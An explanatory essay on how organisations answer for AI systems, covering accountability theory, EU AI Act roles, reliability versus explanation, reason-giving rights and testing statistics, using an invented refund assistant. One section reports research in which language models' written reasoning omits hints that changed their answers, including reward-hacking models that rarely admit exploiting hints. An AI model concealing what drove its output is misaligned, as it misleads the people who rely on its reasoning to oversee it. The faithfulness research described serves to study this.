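# Accountability for organisations that build and deploy AI systems, when behaviour must be shown rather than explained

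## What does it mean for an organisation to be accountable for an AI system?

Accountability is a relationship in which an organisation must answer for its conduct to someone who can question it, judge its answers and see that consequences follow. That someone may be a court, a regulator, a customer or the organisation's own board. Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, assess borrowers and deal with customers, and they remain answerable for the results. Much of the behaviour of these systems comes from training on data rather than from written rules, so the organisation that ships the product often cannot explain how a particular output came about. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives this difficulty as a reason for regulating AI, because when nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it becomes hard to tell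 whether a job applicant or a benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged.

An organisation that cannot explain why its AI system behaves as it does can still measure what the system does, keep records that outsiders can test, and name the people and companies that answer for the results. Whether that is enough depends on what accountability requires.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

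Many writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union officials and agencies were accountable at all, but found the word too vague to use. He compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

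Each part of the definition rules something out. A company that is free to choose what it publishes and when is under no duty. If it releases documents to the world at large, it has no forum, because nobody in particular has the task of scrutinising them. Bovens therefore treats transparency only as a precondition of accountability. The possibility of consequences, even if the forum never uses it, separates being held to account from passing on information as a courtesy. Some scholars think reporting and debate suffice, but Bovens disagrees. He interprets consequences broadly, to include bad publicity as well as fines and damages. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

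Accountability in this narrow sense concerns past conduct. Bovens distinguishes it from control, which includes giving orders in advance, but accepts that people tend to behave differently when they expect hard questions later. A release meeting at a software company is therefore a form of control. It becomes relevant to accountability once someone has to defend the decision to an outsider.

Bovens had ministers and agencies in mind, so his idea of accountability had to be adapted to AI. Two papers from 2026, *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* and *No One to Blame*, credit the main step to a 2020 review by Wieringa. According to the summary in *No One to Blame*, the account must cover the people around a system as well as the software, so that developers and users each explain and justify its design, use and outcomes. *LAAF* (2026),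 a framework for applications that run on large language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens left implicit. These standards matter for systems that make mistakes at a measurable rate, because a forum that learns that a system errs in two cases out of a hundred cannot pass judgement until it knows how many errors are too many.

### Giving an account and being held responsible

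Bovens's definition combines giving an explanation with being held responsible, but *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) separates them. Being held responsible means undergoing the forum's response, which may be blame, a demand for apology, an order to pay compensation or a punishment, and sometimes praise. More people owe explanations than bear responsibility. For example, an employee may have to give evidence in court after an accident, even though the employer had the legal duty to the victim.

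The practical worry is that explanation displaces responsibility. A company can publish a great deal about its model and still leave an injured person with nobody to claim against. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that transparency and explainability remain aspirations unless someone can call an organisation to account for them.

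Porter and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of account, with a medical example.

- A descriptive account states what happened: the system recommended insulin.
- A causal account states what produced an effect: the insulin brought the patient's glucose down.
- A normative account gives the reasons why something was right: simpler treatments had failed, and insulin was likely to preserve the patient's life.

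Porter and colleagues argue that accountability needs normative accounts above all, and that technical tools do not supply them. Explainability techniques can estimate which features of the input, such as the patient's weight or age, counted most towards a recommendation. They can also approximate a causal account by indicating that a different input would have led to a different output. Neither result establishes whether insulin was the right treatment. The developers, or the people who chose to use the system, have to justify the treatment themselves, and Porter and colleagues warn that some will use the technical data to avoid doing so.

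The law often requires less than morality does to hold someone responsible. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, a court considers only whether the defendant has the required connection to the harm. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer behaved well. An organisation can therefore be liable for an AI system even if it can neither explain the system nor justify using it.

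### Why a learned model differs from a bridge

For most of the history of engineering, makers could support a claim of safety by explaining the design. For example, if a steel beam rests on a support at each end, spans a length *L* and carries an even load of *w* per metre, the bending moment at its middle is *wL*²/8. An engineer divides this by a number that depends only on the beam's cross-section to get the greatest bending stress, then checks that the stress is well below what the steel can bear. The engineer knows before anyone cuts the steel that doubling the span would quadruple the stress. Real bridges are also subject to uncertain soil, fatigue and bad welds, so engineers add safety margins and inspections, but these supplement a calculation of how the whole structure will behave based on its parts.

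The makers of a learned model have no such calculation. They choose the form of the model, collect the training data and write the training procedure. A program then feeds examples through the model, measures the error, slightly adjusts a very large number of numerical settings to reduce it, and repeats. The makers know every step of this process, and they can work out any single output exactly by running the model. But they cannot derive a general claim, such as "this model will never promise a refund that the policy forbids", from the finished settings, because no single setting stands for a rule about refunds.

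*Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (OpenAI, 2024) makes the same contrast with cars. Engineers can assess a car from the specifications of its components, but AI developers design the algorithm that trains a neural network, not the network itself. The paper presents research into the inner workings of OpenAI's models, so it describes an obstacle that researchers are studying and that isn't necessarily permanent. For now, anyone who wants to know how a model will treat a certain kind of request mostly has to send it such requests and count the different responses.

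### An invented refund assistant

In an invented example, an online retailer sells household goods to customers in the EU and the United Kingdom. A separate company, the model developer, has trained a general-purpose language model on data the retailer has never seen, and sells access to the model. The retailer's engineers write instructions for the model, connect it to the order records and the payment system, and put the resulting assistant on the retailer's website under the retailer's name. The assistant can look up an order and answer questions about the returns policy, which the model developer has never seen. It can also refund up to €150 without approval, and it passes larger claims to staff.

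The assistant could harm both customers and the retailer. It may refuse a customer's valid claim, or make a promise that the customer relies on and the retailer later declines to honour. Someone may get the assistant to reveal a stranger's order. Customers who write in a second language may get worse results than fluent ones without any of them noticing. The retailer loses money if a fraudster collects refunds for goods nobody bought.

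If the invented assistant refuses to refund a faulty kettle and the customer complains, the retailer might respond with any of four things that people ordinarily call an "explanation".

An *explanation of design* is an account of how a system works and why it therefore behaves as it does. The retailer can give one for the €150 limit, which its engineers wrote as ordinary program code outside the model. They can show from the code that the payment system will reject anything larger. In that respect the assistant resembles the bridge. But the refusal came from the model, and neither the retailer nor the model developer can derive it from how the model works.

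*Reasons for a decision* are an account, for the person affected, of what led to one particular result. The retailer might tell the customer that the order record showed her return on day 40 and that the policy allows 30 days. It can do so without understanding the model, provided that its records show what the assistant looked up and that this led to the refusal. A good justification found afterwards does not count. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers about the EU's AI Act, people have a legal right to demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal effects for them.

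A *justification*, the normative account of Porter and colleagues, sets out why the organisation thinks a result, or the use of the system as a whole, was right. The retailer may have to justify both refusing this customer and letting software refuse anyone without a person looking at the claim. A good reason for refusing this customer does not settle whether software should be allowed to refuse claims on its own.

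*Behavioural evidence* consists of measurements of what a system does in tests, trials or use that do not rely on knowing how it works inside. The retailer could give the assistant a thousand old claims that experienced staff had settled and count how often it refuses a valid one. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) treats test results as the evidence that an organisation using a system owes to its forum. Such evidence only describes behaviour. The kettle's owner cannot learn from the count why the assistant refused her claim, and somebody still has to argue that the error rate is acceptable. People disagree about whether behavioural evidence can replace an explanation of the system's design.

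### Provider, deployer and the EU AI Act

Before a forum can ask for any of these, it has to find the right actor. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the person at the top, any member of the group, or each individual in proportion to their part. Courts and regulators often take the simpler approach of holding the organisation itself accountable.

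EU law on AI largely takes that simpler course too, and assigns duties to two main roles. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under their authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a firm that develops a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

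Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, a deployer has "authority" over an AI system because it takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. Technical control is not necessary, so an organisation cannot escape being a deployer because it does not understand the system. Employees who act on the company's instructions do not become deployers themselves.

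One company can be both provider and deployer, as the invented retailer is. It put the assistant into service under its own name, which makes it a provider, and it uses the assistant in its own business, which makes it a deployer. The model developer is the provider of the underlying model. If the retailer had bought a finished assistant from a vendor and switched it on unchanged, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer only a deployer. These roles determine each company's duties under the Act, but not how the companies share liability for a loss.

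The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four classes of risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and certain safety components of products such as lifts. Before putting these systems on the market, providers must manage their risks, document them, and provide for activity logs and human oversight. Chatbots and systems that generate content are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems, such as spam filters, are subject to no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties have not yet started. According to the law firm Cooley, they were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into products.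 An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

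A system's risk class depends on its intended use. Handling refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Risk levels*, counts customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none. If the invented retailer used the same model to rank job applicants, the system would be high-risk. For the refund assistant, the retailer's main duty under the Act is to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

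Older law also applies to the retailer, so it can face serious liability even if the AI Act puts its system in a lightly regulated class. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its landing page for *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists processing refunds as one use of AI agents. The CMA's guidance makes a business as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This responsibility does not depend on whether the business can explain the agent. The business risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

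### Who could demand an account of the refunds

The invented retailer faces several forums at once, each of which wants different information and applies its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The owner of the kettle wants reasons and her money. A court that hears her claim will want to know what the assistant told her and what the contract and consumer law required. The CMA would care more about the pattern across thousands of customers, where behavioural evidence is most useful. The retailer's board may ask why anyone gave the software access to the payment system, a question that requires a justification.

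All of them depend on the records the retailer has kept. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's model to record-keeping and concludes that any record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. Without a log of the conversation, the retailer could not give the kettle's owner reliable reasons.

An organisation may not wish to answer for its AI system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) studies people who demand explanations, remedies or changes from the organisations behind AI systems. Some organisations comply or make partial concessions, while others deflect or refuse. A customer who complains to the retailer claims standing as a forum, but she can do little to impose consequences on her own. Her demand carries more weight when a court or the CMA can take it up.

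## Can evidence of behaviour replace an explanation?

A court or regulator that can make an organisation answer must still decide what counts as an answer. If the invented retailer cannot explain why its assistant's model behaves as it does, it can offer test results instead. A sceptical forum may see these as a poor substitute for an explanation, while another may see them as better evidence. Much of the debate comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. The debate gives good grounds for accepting test results in place of an explanation of design, as long as the tests match the decision people will use the system to make. The grounds are much weaker for accepting test results in place of a justification or the reasons for a decision.

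### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Such a requirement would exclude "black boxes", systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. London pointed out that doctors already use treatments they do not fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject London's conclusion but accept that these examples weigh heavily against banning opaque systems outright.

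London also argued that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of them developed the disease and died than in the control group. Both treatments had a plausible explanation for why they should work, and patients' outcomes proved it wrong.

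These failures are common because medical researchers understand their subject less completely than structural engineers understand theirs. An engineer can derive the stress in a beam from well-established causes. A drug developer usually starts with a theory too, but according to London about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than the ability to explain when theories are this unreliable. If a hospital chooses a simpler model that misses more disease, its patients are harmed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some other benefit that makes up for this harm.

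London wants regulators to limit even accurate systems to the tasks for which they have been shown to work, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions. Developers should test each system on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real use and look for the point at which its accuracy breaks down. They should also compare it with existing care in trials that measure benefits to patients, and keep checking it after release. By this standard, a forum could learn little about the invented refund assistant from the model developer's general test scores. The retailer would need results for refund claims under its own policy.

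The comparison with lithium is weak in one respect, because a doctor can look up who took part in the lithium trials, how old they were and how many improved, and judge whether a particular patient resembles them. A system that draws on a vast mixture of data may recommend a treatment for a patient unlike anyone in a published trial, leaving the doctor with nothing to compare. But even with lithium, the doctor knows who benefited without knowing how the drug works. The objection therefore justifies demanding better evidence about the cases a system was tested on, and it doesn't refute London's main point.

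### Reliability as a ground for trust

London's examples show that people trust treatments they cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to show when such trust is justified. They first raise a problem with relying on transparency. Suppose one program classifies skin cancers and a second produces a readable account of how the first does it, perhaps as a decision tree. A doctor who relies on the account needs a reason to believe it describes the first program correctly. But the second program is also too complex to follow and may leave out variables that matter, so the doctor is still relying on an opaque program.

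Their alternative is computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán had developed earlier with Formanek. It holds that a person is justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy dose that a system calculates because the system is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation. The formal definition compares two probabilities. If *T* means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

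Pr(*T* | the system is reliable) > Pr(*T* | the system is unreliable and its earlier good results were luck).

The inequality itself is hardly controversial. The difficulty is that a reliable system and a lucky one can have the same record so far, and an outsider has to tell them apart. Durán and Formanek suggest four kinds of evidence:

- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
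- *Robustness analysis*: they check whether a result reflects something central to the model or merely an artefact of how they built it.
- *Track record*: they look at earlier successes and failures with similar methods.
- *Expert knowledge*: people who know the field judge the system and its results.

People can gather evidence of a system's behaviour without following its computation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls this approach "externalist" because the grounds for trust lie outside the algorithm. The number of tests needed to rule out luck is a statistical question.

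Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this convincing but note an inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma first say that reliability does not require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This matters for accountability because, if nobody can establish reliability without some insight into the model, behavioural evidence can only supplement an explanation. However, the four kinds of evidence do not seem to need that insight, so the first statement fits the theory better.

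A more serious objection is that a system can be reliable at one place and time but not another. Véliz and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that learns to predict severe cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep predicting severe cancer there, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The mistake is hard to see because the patients survive. Véliz and colleagues also point out that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that the same cancer system may be less reliable in a Copenhagen hospital than in the New York one where it began.

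The factory example shows a weakness in old or narrow tests more than in testing itself. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised controlled trials would reveal the unnecessary operations, and those trials also provide behavioural evidence. But being able to read a model can suggest what to test. Before anyone ran a trial, a doctor who could see that the system relied on a patient's district might ask whether the factory was still open.

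### Why explanations of a model can mislead

The case for behavioural evidence is stronger because accurate explanations of learned models are hard to get. Most available explanations come from *post-hoc* methods, which approximate a model after training by studying how its outputs vary with its inputs. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. Another method, SHAP, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features of the case. If a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 25% for one applicant, SHAP divides the 15-percentage-point difference among her income, her debts and the model's other inputs.

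*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises the case against post-hoc explanations before defending them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the original unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Eiband and colleagues found that people reported similar levels of trust whether they had seen a genuine explanation or an empty one. Customers' satisfaction with an organisation's explanations is therefore poor evidence that those explanations are true.

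Language models can also produce accounts of themselves. Many of them write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader may take it for a record of how the model reached the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 in an experiment that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by telling the model which answer the user favoured. If the hint changed the model's answer, it had clearly influenced the result, and an accurate account would mention it. The test measures how often that happens:

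acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more accurate. In a further test, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

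Young repeated the main test on 12 newer and older models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was the user's own suggested answer. Low rates are not inevitable, since models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

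These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The experiments also used exam questions with planted hints, which are unlike most real requests, but they show that a fluent account can leave out something that changed the answer. Another of Young's findings matters more to customers, because they usually see only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but in only about 28.6% of the final answers.

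The invented retailer should therefore be careful with its assistant's account of a refusal. If the assistant tells the kettle's owner that she returned it too late, that may be true without being the reason for the refusal. The retailer can check the date against the order record, but it cannot confirm from the model's reasoning alone that the date led to the refusal.

Research on the inner workings of models, known as interpretability, might eventually provide something better. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now prioritises safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious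 reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some of Anthropic's monitoring now relies on tools that inspect a model's internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For now, a forum that required a full explanation of design would rule out every product built on a large language model, however well it performed.

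### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

The best-known argument for models that people can understand comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually send these patients straight to intensive care. The extra care had kept many of them alive, and the model learned from their outcomes. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who could safely go home might have sent away the patients who most needed help. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read, so they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

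London replies that the network was biased only if someone used it for the wrong purpose. It correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were already giving, which could help find patients who need more than standard care. The records could not show who would die without treatment, because every patient in them had received some. On this view, the hospital's mistake would be to use a prediction about treated patients to decide whom to treat. The remedy is to specify the decision precisely, test the system for that decision, and use it for nothing else.

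The reply is right about the cause of the problem but understates how hard the remedy is. Suppose the hospital tests the network on records held back from training. Asthma patients survived in those records too, so the network scores well, and the better it has learned the dangerous pattern, the higher it scores. A trial that let the network decide who went home would expose the fault, but only by harming patients. To avoid that harm, someone has to suspect the problem before the trial begins.

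A readable model makes that easier because it lists asthma among the things that lower the predicted risk, and a doctor who sees the list will probably object. Behavioural testing can reveal the same thing without access to the model's workings. Testers delete asthma from a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rises. But they first have to think of asthma, and of every other condition that might have a similar effect. Organisations that rely on behavioural evidence therefore need people who know the subject well enough to suggest what to vary.

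Staff at the invented retailer may have refunded regular customers more readily, so an assistant that copied their decisions would score well on old claims. To discover that the assistant favours regular customers, the retailer would have to change the customer's history in a claim and keep the rest the same.

### What people gain from a model they can follow

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard offer a broader defence of interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. They first argue that doctors may refuse to use a system they do not understand, however accurate it is. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject a system's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if the system seems opaque to them. If enough doctors react this way, patients might benefit more from a less accurate system that doctors will use.

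That prediction about behaviour can be wrong in either direction. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable automated systems are. Nor does everyone insist on understanding medical systems. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. An organisation should find out how its own staff and customers respond before it gives up accuracy for a model they can understand.

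Their second argument is that an accurate diagnosis does not necessarily make patients healthier. Whether it does depends on how the doctor uses it, how the patient responds and whether treatment is available. This is a strong objection to anyone who offers an accuracy score as proof of benefit. But London would agree with much of it, since he also asks for trials that measure patient outcomes. The objection shows that an organisation should test the system together with the people who use it.

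The third argument, made by Rudin, is that there is often no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability, because interpretable models can match black boxes, particularly on structured data with meaningful categories, such as medical records. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if its makers had shown that no interpretable model was as accurate. If she is right about a given task, choosing the interpretable model does not leave patients worse off. London's argument then does not apply to that task, and an organisation that still chose the black box would have to explain why.

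This is more useful for a lender, whose data are largely figures such as income and debt, than for a retailer that wants software to hold conversations. But the retailer could have the language model find out what the customer bought and what went wrong, and then have ordinary code apply the 30-day rule. The retailer could explain exactly how the rule was applied, and would need behavioural evidence only for how well the model gathers the facts. If the retailer instead left the model to do something it could have written as a rule, a forum might reasonably ask why.

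Even approximate explanations can be useful. Joshua Hatherley criticised post-hoc methods in the 2022 paper with Sparrow and Howard, but defended them in 2025 with Munch and Bjerring. The three still accept that these methods do not reproduce a model's reasoning. They argue that scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are strictly false, and that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. In one study they cite, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system marked the areas that had influenced its output than when it did not. The marks helped them follow the system's correct findings and overrule its mistakes.

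Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also cite contrary research, including a study in which explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse. Whether an explanation helps should therefore be measured for each task. The radiology result also does not show whether the explanation was true. A rough map can help a radiologist notice an error, but a hospital could not rely on it in court to establish why the system made that error.

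The comparison with human experts has limits. People do misreport their reasons, but a court can cross-examine them, look for other evidence of their motives and hold them to the same reasons in the next case. A court cannot question a saliency map, so the organisation that relies on it has to find someone who can answer follow-up questions.

### Why neither tests nor explanations justify a decision

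An organisation could have excellent test results and a faithful explanation and still be wrong to act on its system's output. Durán and Jongsma make this point even though they defend trust in black boxes. They describe a system that reliably detects when a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the same prediction but disagree about how much unnecessary treatment to accept in order to prevent one infection. Measuring the system's accuracy cannot settle that disagreement.

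An explanation does not settle it either. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard insist, as Porter and colleagues do, that explaining a judgement does not justify it. If the doctors learned that the baby's heart rate had contributed most to the prediction, they would know more about the system but would still have to decide about the antibiotics.

Véliz and colleagues add that a system's output may already contain value judgements. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have weighed a longer life against more pain in a way the patient cannot see. Even a diagnosis may depend on somebody's view of what a normal body is like. Reliability does not solve this problem, because a system can reliably apply a standard that the patient would reject. The organisation that chose the training target has to identify these judgements and defend them. It can do this without understanding the finished model, because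 people chose the target before training began.

The invented retailer faces the same task on a smaller scale. If tests show that its assistant refuses two valid claims in every hundred, the retailer has to argue that this is acceptable. It might point out that experienced staff wrongly refuse three, or that any customer can ask a person to review the decision. It would also have to consider whether the errors fall mainly on customers who write in a second language. These arguments use the test results, but they also depend on a view about what the retailer owes its customers, which someone at the company has to be willing to defend.

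### Where the law requires reasons

People also want reasons for practical purposes that an error rate cannot serve. A patient who understands why a doctor recommends a treatment can choose better between the options and may be more willing to put up with side effects. Someone refused a loan may want to correct a mistake, challenge the decision or improve their chances next time. Some laws therefore give individuals a right to reasons, whatever the system's overall record.

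The main source of this right in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor.

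The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

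The judgment does not require the company to account for every setting in its model, but a general description of the model is not enough, because the customer is entitled to know what happened to her own data. The operator of a black box can also follow the Court's suggestion, since it can find out how a different figure would have changed the result just by running the system again.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from deployers of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A person can therefore use this right even if an employee made the final choice, which may put the decision outside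 the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the high-risk category, and the EU has postponed the duties for that category, so the GDPR is the firmer basis for a claim until those duties start.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has long had one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted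 against her. The regulation contains no exception for models that the lender finds hard to explain.

None of these rules clearly entitles the kettle's owner to an explanation of the refund model. A refused refund for a kettle may not be significant enough to qualify under the GDPR, and refunds are not a high-risk use under the AI Act. She can still claim under consumer law that the kettle was faulty, and the retailer will then have to defend the refusal on its merits.

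### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans. It refuses an applicant who earns €2,400 a month after tax and already pays €900 a month on other debts. She asks why, and the bank sends her its test report.

The bank had tested the model on 10,000 past loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,000 and defaulted on 1,000. The model would have refused 700 of the people who defaulted and 450 of those who repaid. The report therefore states that the model wrongly refuses only 5% of good borrowers (450 of 9,000).

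This is useful to the bank's regulator, but the model has refused the applicant, so she is no longer a typical good borrower. Of the 1,150 past borrowers the model would have refused, 450 repaid, or about 39%. If new applicants resemble past borrowers, about the same share of those it refuses would have repaid. The applicant now knows that mistakes are common among refusals like hers, but not whether the bank made one in her case, what counted against her or what she could do about it.

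The bank could instead tell her that the model would have approved the loan if her monthly repayments had been €700 or less and everything else had been the same. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended for automated decisions in 2018. To produce it, the bank keeps the applicant's other details fixed, lowers the repayment figure step by step and reruns the same version of the model until the decision changes. The bank can do this without knowing why the decision changes at €700.

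If the applicant paid off a loan in the spring and now pays only €650, the bank used an outdated figure and she can ask it to decide again. If the figure is correct, she knows that reducing her debts would have changed the result. If the bank had found that a different postcode would have been enough, she might have grounds to complain of discrimination. A US notice might tell her only that her obligations were too high in relation to her income, not how far she was from approval.

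The statement is also more trustworthy than a reason that someone makes up afterwards. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring imagine a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. The budget may be a good reason to say no, but it doesn't predict what he will do, because he would refuse even if the money were available. The bank, by contrast, has checked that changing its stated reason changes the result. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison when they added a hint to a question and checked whether the answer changed.

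A counterfactual can still mislead because the bank chooses which one to give. An income of €3,000 might also have secured the loan, and the bank could mention whichever fact sounds most reasonable and leave out the postcode. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the bank to disclose the smallest changes that would have altered the result, including changes to details the applicant cannot control. The counterfactual also does not promise her a loan next year, since the bank may have replaced the model by then, and it does not justify the refusal. She may accept that the €900 led to the refusal and still ask why the bank should consider it too much, given that she has never missed a payment.

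The method works well for a lender because an application consists of separate figures that the lender can change one at a time. It also requires access to the model and the data behind the decision, which a company that buys a finished score may not have. The invented retailer would find the method harder to use. A conversation about a broken kettle has no single figure for how convincingly the customer described the fault, and a language model may give different answers to the same message. The retailer would have to run each version of the conversation many times and compare how often the assistant refused. It could then tell the customer that mentioning the fault in her first message would have made a refusal less likely, but not that she would certainly have got the refund.

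## How much testing shows that a system behaves acceptably?

Suppose the invented retailer tests its refund assistant on 3,000 conversations and finds no wrong refunds. Even an assistant that pays out wrongly once in every 5,000 conversations, on average, would pass the same test more often than not. The strength of the retailer's claim depends on how many conversations it tested and how many failed.

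### What a clean test rules out

Call the assistant's true failure rate *p*, the share of all conversations in which it would pay a refund it should not. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*. If the conversations do not affect one another, the chance that *n* of them all go well is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

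(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

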